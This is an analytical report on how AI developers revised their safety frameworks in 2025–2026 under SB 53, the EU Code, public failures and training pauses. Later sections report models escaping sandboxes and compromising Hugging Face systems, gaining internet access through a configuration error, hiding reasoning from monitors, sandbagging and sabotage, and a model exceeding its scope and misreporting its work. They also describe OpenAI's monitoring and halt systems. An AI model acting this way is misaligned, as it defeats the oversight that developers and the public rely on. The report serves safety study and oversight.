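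GovAI proposed some additions that would add little burden, including a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before the release of any model above a certain capability level. The second would extend a power that the board and the Trust now have only when Anthropic relies on comparisons with its competitors. It would also place the check before the release, when a refusal could still stop it.

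## Changes made to meet law and government requirements

Two laws now require some of the procedures that developers used to adopt by choice. California's SB 53 applies to large frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

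The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives them one way to show that they meet those duties. Its safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, covers severe risks. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

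Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show compliance another way.

### What the two texts require

| Subject | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
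| Risk tiers | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached | A description of the developer's thresholds |
| Decision to go ahead | Develop, release or use a model only if its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | A description of how the developer reviews risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use |
| Internal use | The same rule applies | A description of how the developer manages the risk, and regular summaries of its assessments for the state |
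| External evaluation | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | A description of how the developer uses third parties |
| Review of the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | At least once a year |
| Account of changes | A changelog saying how and why the text changed; an unredacted copy to the EU's AI Office within five business days | The new text and a justification, published within 30 days of a material change |
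| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe what they do. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly for this reason, preferring disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier California bill. Developers choose the commitments in their own frameworks, but SB 53 requires them to comply with those commitments, and California's Attorney General can seek a penalty if they do not.

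The EU Code goes further. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must set risk tiers for each and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. These forecasts could give regulators time to prepare. Signatories must also let independent evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one they have already found safe, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

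Neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies where the tiers should be. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for an imaginary developer, with each clause marked as coming from the Code, SB 53, or neither. In one example tier, a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this tier or its safeguards. The framework aims to meet or exceed both sets of requirements, but METR says it does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

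For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue, while the European maximum is at least 3%. For the largest developers, $1 million is trivial, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably matter more.

### New commitments, old practices and lower standards

A legal duty can lead a developer to make a new commitment or to write down something it already does. It can also give the developer a reason to lower a stricter commitment to the legal minimum. The table groups the main changes by these three effects.

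| Document | Change | Matching requirement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Tiers for weapons, cyber offence, and sabotage and loss of control | Thresholds (SB 53) | Mostly existing practice; no cyber tiers in its voluntary policy |
| Anthropic, same framework, March 2026 | "Nascent" tiers for harmful manipulation | Tiers for four named risks (EU) | New commitment |
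| xAI, December 2025 | Adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk and keeps its own numerical limits | Published framework (SB 53) | Mostly existing practice |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discusses improvements every twelve months instead of six | Yearly review (both) | Lowered to the legal minimum |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Tiers for loss of control, mostly exploratory | Tiers for four named risks (EU) | Partly new |
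| OpenAI, same framework | Changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update | Account of changes (both) | Existing practice with a new deadline |
| xAI, June 2026 | Manipulation risk, a full yearly assessment and a documented security goal | Risk assessment and security (EU) | New commitments |
| xAI, June 2026 | Replaces numerical limits with a judgement that risk is "acceptable" | Acceptance criteria (EU) | Loosened, though the Code asks for measurable tiers |

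Anthropic's first compliance framework for SB 53, California's AI safety law, mainly described existing practice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with the law. Anthropic wrote that much of the framework reflected "an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

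Putting a practice into a legal document can still strengthen the commitment, because the company can then drop it only by changing a text that the state can enforce. SB 53 also makes some earlier tightening look less voluntary. When Anthropic expanded its internal reporting process in early 2026, the law already required an anonymous channel for staff who handle severe risks, with quarterly reports to officers and directors. Anthropic's process goes further by also covering its other staff.

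xAI's June revision contains the clearest new commitments. In December, xAI said its security was good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. In June, xAI promised to maintain a documented security goal that also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers, and to review it every year. The EU Code requires signatories to have such a goal and to include insiders. xAI does not say how capable a state attacker its security must withstand, so the new commitment is broader than the old one but still hard to test.

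The same revision shows that legal language can replace more exact rules. The December framework allowed xAI to deploy a system only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The June framework drops both this limit and the pass mark for honesty. It says "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but its sections on the individual risks do not describe any tiers. That sentence and the one before it appear word for word in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which was published a month earlier and does have tiers. The two companies may have used a common source.

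xAI may also have missed a legal deadline. SB 53 requires a published justification within 30 days of a material change, and Zhu, whose collection runs to September 2026, found no account of the June revision. It loosened 24 commitments and tightened 10. xAI could argue that the revision was not "material", since the law does not define the word, but that would be a hard case to make for a rewrite of this size.

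### Microsoft's review interval

Microsoft switched from discussing its framework every six months to discussing it once a year. In its changelog, quoted by Zhu, it describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

Microsoft did not need to change anything to comply, because both laws require at least one review a year and it already reviewed its framework twice a year.

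Microsoft may have had a legal reason to make this change anyway. Suppose it relies on this document under SB 53 and holds one discussion in January and the next in September. That gap would violate the 2025 text, and Microsoft could face a penalty, but the 2026 text would allow it. A law that punishes broken promises makes it riskier to promise more than the law requires, so a cautious lawyer would advise against it.

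This is a drawback of making frameworks enforceable. The loss here is small because a meeting about possible improvements does not itself protect anyone, although six months is a long time in AI development. The same incentive would matter far more if it led a company to remove a security requirement or a promise to delay a release.

The revision made 21 changes, nine of which loosened commitments. Microsoft's changelog has six items and, by Zhu's strict measure, clearly identifies only three of the 21 changes. Zhu does not attribute the other loosening changes to the law.

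### Two documents with different legal force

Anthropic has a legal framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI likewise has a legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, alongside its voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU Code.

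A company that keeps its voluntary safety policy separate from its legal obligations can experiment in that policy without making each experiment a legal duty. This reduces the incentive to cut every promise to the minimum. The voluntary policy can also cover dangers that the law does not mention.

The drawback of a separate legal framework is that the strictest promises may end up in the document that is hardest to enforce. Under its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards. OpenAI's legal framework describes Tier 3 for cyber offence in nearly the same words as the Critical threshold. But in that document, OpenAI commits only to not deploying the model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high, not to halting development.

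If OpenAI had continued developing Astra without safeguards, it would clearly have broken its voluntary framework, but California would have had a weaker case against it. The state could argue that the two documents belong together, since OpenAI says that together they describe its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for governance details. It could also argue that both documents fit SB 53's broad definition of a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating one's own framework. The EU might have had a better case, because signatories to the Code promise to continue development only if the risk is acceptable.

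For the first five months of 2026, the Preparedness Framework was the only document in Zhu's collection that could have served as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. When OpenAI published a separate legal document in May, it therefore probably made the Preparedness Framework less enforceable without changing its text.

SB 53 still affects voluntary policies by banning materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For example, Anthropic might break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law, but it could face a penalty if it then claimed to have kept the promise.

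OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, describes a warning sign for loss of control that its voluntary Preparedness Framework lacks. The Preparedness Framework lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as subjects for research, without thresholds. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it does work broadly equivalent to an expert's on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they cover the risks of self-improvement.

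A separate compliance framework also offers little protection against loosening if the company keeps revising it to match its voluntary policy. Anthropic has done this twice. It changed a weapons threshold in its voluntary policy on 26 May 2026 and made a similar change to the compliance framework on 8 June. On 8 July, it made the voluntary policy's threshold for automated AI research harder to cross, and on 24 July it updated the compliance framework "to align with updates" to the voluntary policy, according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces. The law required Anthropic to justify the change, but it did not require the new threshold to be as strict as the old one.

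### Did the laws cause the changes?

Many of the commitments in these legal documents are older than the laws. Anthropic and OpenAI had thresholds and matching safeguards in 2023. Anthropic published a list of changes in October 2024 and OpenAI did so in April 2025, before anyone required it. OpenAI's rules on internal use also date from April 2025. On 22 September 2025, a week before California enacted SB 53, Google DeepMind added its review before large-scale internal use.

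Companies can prepare for a legal duty before it applies, so a change that predates the duty may still be a response to it. California's legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the final EU Code appeared that July. Both may have influenced Google DeepMind's September revision, although the company attributed it to research, outside collaboration and experience.

Harmful manipulation provides better evidence. The EU Code names it as a risk and SB 53 does not. Anthropic's voluntary policy has never had a threshold for it, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary policy in April 2025, but both companies now cover manipulation in their legal frameworks. The Code is the most likely reason for the difference between each company's two documents. xAI added manipulation in June 2026 and cited the Code as the source of its terminology.

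The resulting commitments are limited, however. Anthropic calls its tiers nascent. OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulation, and says that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model. But the Code allows signatories to replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four it names, and manipulation is one of the four. OpenAI may have given the AI Office tiers that are missing from the public summary.

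There is no clean comparison between these companies and developers that neither law covers. Meta refused to sign the Code but still added 57 commitments in April 2026, more than any other developer, so signing was not necessary for a large expansion. However, SB 53 and the AI Act apply to Meta anyway. Naver is further from both laws' reach, but South Korea has had its own AI law in force since January 2026. Naver's revision that July loosened 11 commitments and tightened four. It replaced a goal of evaluating systems every quarter with assessments before and after launch, which suggests that a company may abandon a fixed schedule even when neither California nor EU law gives it a reason to.

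Amazon and Cohere both signed the Code, but neither had issued a second version of its framework by September 2026. The Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks regularly and to update them "as appropriate", so a developer can review its framework and leave it unchanged.

The duty to explain revisions has had little visible effect so far. When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it wrote that the law ensured commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Zhu found that developers' accounts failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions he could check from before 2026, and 67% in the five from after SB 53 took effect. The difference is too small and the revisions too few to show that the law made accounts worse, but they did not improve. A developer can currently meet its duty by giving a general reason for a revision, so readers may never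 notice which promises it dropped. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

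The promise of outside auditors mostly continues an existing practice at Anthropic, where evaluators from METR already work inside the company. It would be a bigger change for xAI, which said in its December 2025 framework only that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies unredacted information. The promise also goes beyond SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they use third parties but does not require them to hire an auditor.

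The deadline leaves little time to choose an auditor, agree on access and protect confidential information. A company could meet it by signing a contract before any audit begins. Whether each company has hired an auditor by the end of the year will matter less than what the auditors may see and whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval.

The accord has not yet changed any known safety framework, because all six companies published their latest versions before it. The federal commitment to use an outside auditor is voluntary, but if a company writes it into its framework under SB 53, California could penalise the company for breaking it.

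## Tightening after public failures

Developers also change their rules after public failures. In 2025, a flattering version of ChatGPT, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, leaked rules for Meta's chatbots, and offensive posts by xAI's chatbot Grok drew heavy criticism, and each company announced new measures within weeks. The companies put almost all of these measures into product policies and changed their safety frameworks very little.

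### Telling cause from timing

Three conditions help separate a tightening that a failure prompted from one that merely followed it:

- The failure was public.
- The developer tightened a rule soon afterwards.
- The developer gave the failure as its reason, or other good evidence connects the two.

The third condition matters most, because developers change their rules so often that many changes come soon after a scandal by chance. Grok caused scandals on 14 May and 8 July 2025, so anything xAI published between mid-May and early October came within three months of one. A new rule that corrects the exact fault is good evidence of a link, but if the developer had planned the rule before the failure, that is evidence against one.

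| Public failure | What changed | Evidence of a link | Where the change was made | In force in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, 25 April 2025 | Bad model behaviour can block a launch (2 May) | Stated | OpenAI's launch process | Unclear |
| Lawsuit over a teenager's death, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls, age estimation, principles for under-18s | Strong, partly stated | ChatGPT and the Model Spec | Yes, at least the principles |
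| Leaked Meta chatbot rules, 14 August 2025 | Passages removed, new limits for teenagers | Stated for the removal | Product policy | Meta announced stricter limits in January |
| Grok on "white genocide", 14 May 2025 | Published prompts, review of edits, monitoring team | Stated | Product practice | Publication may have lapsed |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, 8 July 2025 | New safety framework (20 August) | Timing only | Safety framework | Replaced twice |

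### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

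OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the launch, some expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

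On 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems in areas such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a rough measure or a tester's judgement. Until then, its blocking tests had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and it had used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to explain the known limitations of even minor updates.

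This is the clearest case of a tightening prompted by a failure, since OpenAI named the failure and changed the rule behind its bad decision. But OpenAI did not extend the change to its Preparedness Framework. It had removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks in a revision ten days before the update and did not restore it afterward. Sycophancy differs from persuasion in that a sycophantic model reinforces what people already think, but both concern a model's influence over its users.

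It is hard to tell whether the promise still held in 2026. OpenAI made it in a blog post, which has no version history.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the longer second one to a good engineering report on a service failure. VentureBeat reported that Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, warned that models tuned for praise become "suck-ups" and that other companies' models had the same problem.

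### Teenagers and ChatGPT

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversations. The update that made ChatGPT more flattering cannot have contributed to his death, because he died on 11 April, two weeks before its release.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It launched parental controls on 29 September. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. These controls help only if parents set them up. In January 2026, OpenAI also began rolling out software that estimates users' ages and applies stricter rules to likely minors.

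OpenAI's August statement referred to recent cases of people in crisis without naming the lawsuit. The new measures address the danger the parents described, which strongly links them to the lawsuit. But the lawsuit may have sped up work that OpenAI already had reason to do. The company had written in its May account of the GPT-4o update that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" and that this would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

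In December 2025, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec and gave them the document's highest level of authority, above instructions from developers and users. OpenAI did not change its Preparedness Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists the December version of the Model Spec as the latest.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, dismissed OpenAI's first promises as vague and said the company should either vouch for ChatGPT's safety or withdraw it. OpenAI has denied in court that it caused Adam's death. The Future of Life Institute says that wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies have since multiplied and that Google is also a defendant.

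### Meta's leaked chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. One passage allowed them to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and said it had removed them. The removal followed questions from Reuters, which is unusually direct evidence that exposure caused the change. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation, complained that Meta had retracted the passages only because it was caught.

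Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and not to have romantic conversations with them. It called these interim measures. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

None of this entered Meta's safety framework. The April 2026 version covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. In it, Meta promises to publish a model spec, as OpenAI does, covering its models' honesty, refusals and "adherence to standards of reasonable care". Such a document could cover how chatbots treat teenagers. But Meta had not published one by June 2026, and there is no sign that the leak prompted the promise.

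### Grok's prompts

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

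xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change. It also said it would stop employees from editing the prompts without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. xAI announced these measures in the same statement that explained the failure, so the link is clear. Publishing the prompts made xAI more open than some larger rivals. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared companies that July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts for their frontier systems.

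The new measures soon proved inadequate. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code that had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI also quoted some of the instructions responsible. One told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct, and it had never appeared in the published prompts (Willison, 2026). Willison called the manual publishing process "clearly not adequate" and urged xAI to publish every new prompt automatically.

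Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation because small prompt changes do not make other companies' models produce racist output. Bicking concluded that xAI must have a looser approach to safety in the model itself. If he is right, reviewing and publishing prompts would not fix the main weakness.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI was still regularly publishing its prompts. Weak evidence suggests that it later stopped. The tracking site SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page, which is undated but appears to be from 2026, lists the most recent change as six months old. Grok's wider problems also continued. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing safety failures, poor age verification and failing content moderation.

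### xAI's August 2025 framework

xAI's first full safety framework is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the antisemitic posts. It would be easy to read it as a response to them, but it was already overdue. In its February draft, xAI (2025) had promised an updated version within three months. The watchdog group The Midas Project put the deadline at 10 May, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. That was four days before Grok's posts about South Africa.

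The text of xAI (2025) does not support a link either, since it mentions neither incident. It states that xAI's models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings, and presents Grok's visibility on X as a way to spot and fix problems quickly. xAI also published no account of the revision.

xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing. Fortune (2025) covered the missing report, and xAI published a model card in August. This criticism may also have had some influence, but again the only evidence is the timing.

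Another company's failure probably prompted one change in xAI's framework. The February draft did not mention sycophancy, but the August version listed it among the tendencies that could increase the risk of losing control of AI. It noted that "some production AI systems" had shown such behaviour, and a footnote cites OpenAI's first post about GPT-4o. This is an exception to the general pattern, because an embarrassing product failure at one company influenced a competitor's rule on catastrophic risk.

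This tightening was small because xAI described a test for sycophancy but set no limit on the result. Its lenient pass mark for honesty was therefore the only numerical threshold for blocking a release over loss of control. xAI kept the sycophancy test and the footnote in December 2025. In June 2026, it dropped both but listed sycophancy among the behaviours it trains its models to avoid.

xAI could have cited its own experience as well. By its own explanation, Grok had repeated the extremist views of users on X in July, which is close to the behaviour that xAI was now calling a risk.

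### Why the frameworks barely changed

The 2025 cases mostly support the view that scandals change rules on present, visible harms more than rules on catastrophic risk. A smaller case from July 2026 also fits. Users discovered that xAI's coding tool could upload whole folders from their computers, including passwords and private documents. Willison reports that xAI switched off data retention by default, promised to delete the data it had collected and published the tool's code. xAI did not revise its safety framework, which was two weeks old.

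Part of the explanation is that frameworks deliberately exclude smaller harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's August 2025 framework focused on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that endangers one teenager falls far below either threshold, so one would expect parental controls to appear in a product policy rather than a framework.

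This doesn't fully excuse xAI, because its failure in May exposed a weakness that also matters for catastrophic risk. Someone had bypassed the company's review process and changed Grok's instructions. In the August framework, xAI relies on those same instructions to make its models refuse dangerous requests and to tell them not to deceive users, but it sets no rule on who may edit them. The promise to review edits would have fitted in the framework, where it would have been harder for xAI to drop quietly.

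OpenAI's main lesson from GPT-4o was to give more weight to testers' judgement when the metrics look good. It said it had always done this in red teaming and high-level safety checks and, if that is true, its framework needed no correction.

Meta and xAI still had poor records on current harms a year after scandals led them to change their rules. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave Meta a D- and xAI an F for current harms, lower than their grades for safety frameworks (C- and D, respectively).

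Meanwhile, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if they approached certain limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Weakening such a pledge has no immediate victims who could sue or talk to reporters, so a company faces less pressure to restore it.

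Failures closer to catastrophic risk may have more effect on frameworks. After its Hugging Face incident in 2026, for example, OpenAI began work on a framework for its new training safeguards. But Stelling and colleagues warn against relying on learning from failures. Older high-risk industries gradually became safer by studying accidents, whereas an AI-enabled biological attack or a loss of control over AI could be irreversible the first time.

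## Safeguards that slowed training or delayed releases

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models and cancelled a launch planned for October. Anthropic stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public. Both companies cited safety as the reason. These steps demanded more of the companies than adding a paragraph to a policy, but some did not tighten their commitments because they only applied rules the company had written years earlier.

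### Estimating what a safeguard costs

Tightening a safety commitment can use compute or time that a developer would have spent elsewhere, or reduce its revenue. Developers rarely publish the full amounts, but outsiders can roughly estimate them from public statements.

| Cost | How to estimate it | Example from 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Multiply the stated overhead by the work it applies to | OpenAI's monitoring takes about 20% of the inference compute it monitors | OpenAI does not publish how much inference it monitors |
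| Time | Count the days between stopping and restarting | OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Staff and chips may have done other useful work |
| Revenue | Compare actual sales with likely sales from an unrestricted release | OpenAI gives only some customers Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Nobody outside the company knows what the unrestricted product would have earned |

A delay can also be measured in lost compute. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If OpenAI's two-week pause had left 100,000 of them idle, the company would have lost 33.6 million chip-hours (100,000 × 14 × 24), worth about $100 million at an assumed $3 an hour. The real loss was probably smaller, because the pause covered only some training and OpenAI could give the chips other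 work.

Lost revenue is the hardest cost to estimate. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, but that isn't enough to estimate how much other customers would have paid for them.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's slowdowns began with the Hugging Face incident in July. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research systems and of Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

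OpenAI immediately stopped all work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, but it has not given exact dates. In August, it attributed the slowdown both to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and to early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities. In September, it wrote that the pause followed the incident and covered some of Astra's training. The difference matters because OpenAI's framework has a rule for models that reach the Critical threshold but does not require a pause after an incident.

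On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting stricter requirements for the environment in which the training takes place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

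OpenAI's new isolation rules apply to more than Astra. Any work that runs model-written code must now use stronger sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one system does not by itself give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. Work on Astra and on cyber models gets the strictest protection.

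In mid-August, many OpenAI projects were still waiting to move to the new systems, and the company moved safety and alignment work first. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has published a figure only for monitoring.

### What the 20% figure means

OpenAI's monitoring begins with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions in full.

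OpenAI's 20% estimate covers only inference, the work of running a model to produce output. It excludes the compute that reinforcement learning also needs to update the model's weights.

Suppose a training run takes 100 units of compute, 60 for producing answers and 40 for updating the weights. Monitoring adds 20% to the compute for producing answers, or 12 units. OpenAI can use 12% more chips, or it can keep the same chips and let a 30-day run take almost 34 days. In an evaluation, where the model only produces answers, the extra compute would be closer to the full 20%.

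Some reports overstated the share of computing used for monitoring. Constantin described it as "a fifth of the machine", and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to watching other models. Even if a cluster ran only monitored inference, every 100 units of ordinary work would need 20 units of monitoring, so monitoring would use 20 of 120 units, or a sixth. OpenAI also noted that the amount of monitoring compute varies considerably by type of work.

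An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek. OpenAI would therefore have to accept lower profits or do less with the compute it has.

OpenAI later extended similar monitoring to customers who use Astra with tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". Unlike a training pause, which ends after a few weeks, the monitoring uses compute for as long as OpenAI keeps it running, and the amount grows with the number of customers.

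OpenAI is spending more on monitoring while one of its main sources of evidence, the model's written reasoning, is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the internal monitors detecting them. These results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide. In ordinary alignment tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

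### From Astra's release to the November practices

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. In expert-led assessments, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and run commands on the host computer.

OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra did not refuse every request, the company also relied on classifiers, account monitoring and limits on access. It released Astra on 3 September but at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI warned that the new checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

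It is hard to calculate how long the safeguards delayed Astra. OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first warning, but it had not set a launch date when it gave that warning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Without the safeguards, OpenAI might have launched the model in mid-August, or it might have needed most of those 27 days for other preparations.

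A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, so OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it investigated and fixed the problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Besides using compute, monitoring can therefore delay development, because a company may have to stop work when it detects a problem.

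During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

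OpenAI gave up any extra revenue the shelved model would have earned until the next one was ready. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap was probably a matter of weeks. The company may also have had commercial reasons, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. But the decision shows that OpenAI was willing to withhold a newer model even though its predecessor was already on sale.

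In October, METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps, and OpenAI widened its coverage.

On 18 November, the company described its practices in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and again before release to the public. EconoTimes lists several other rules:

- OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to escape from its sandboxes.
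- If a frontier research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work.
- A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt it. If Control Room itself fails, output from frontier research models stops too.
- Employees can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group handles disagreements about disclosure.

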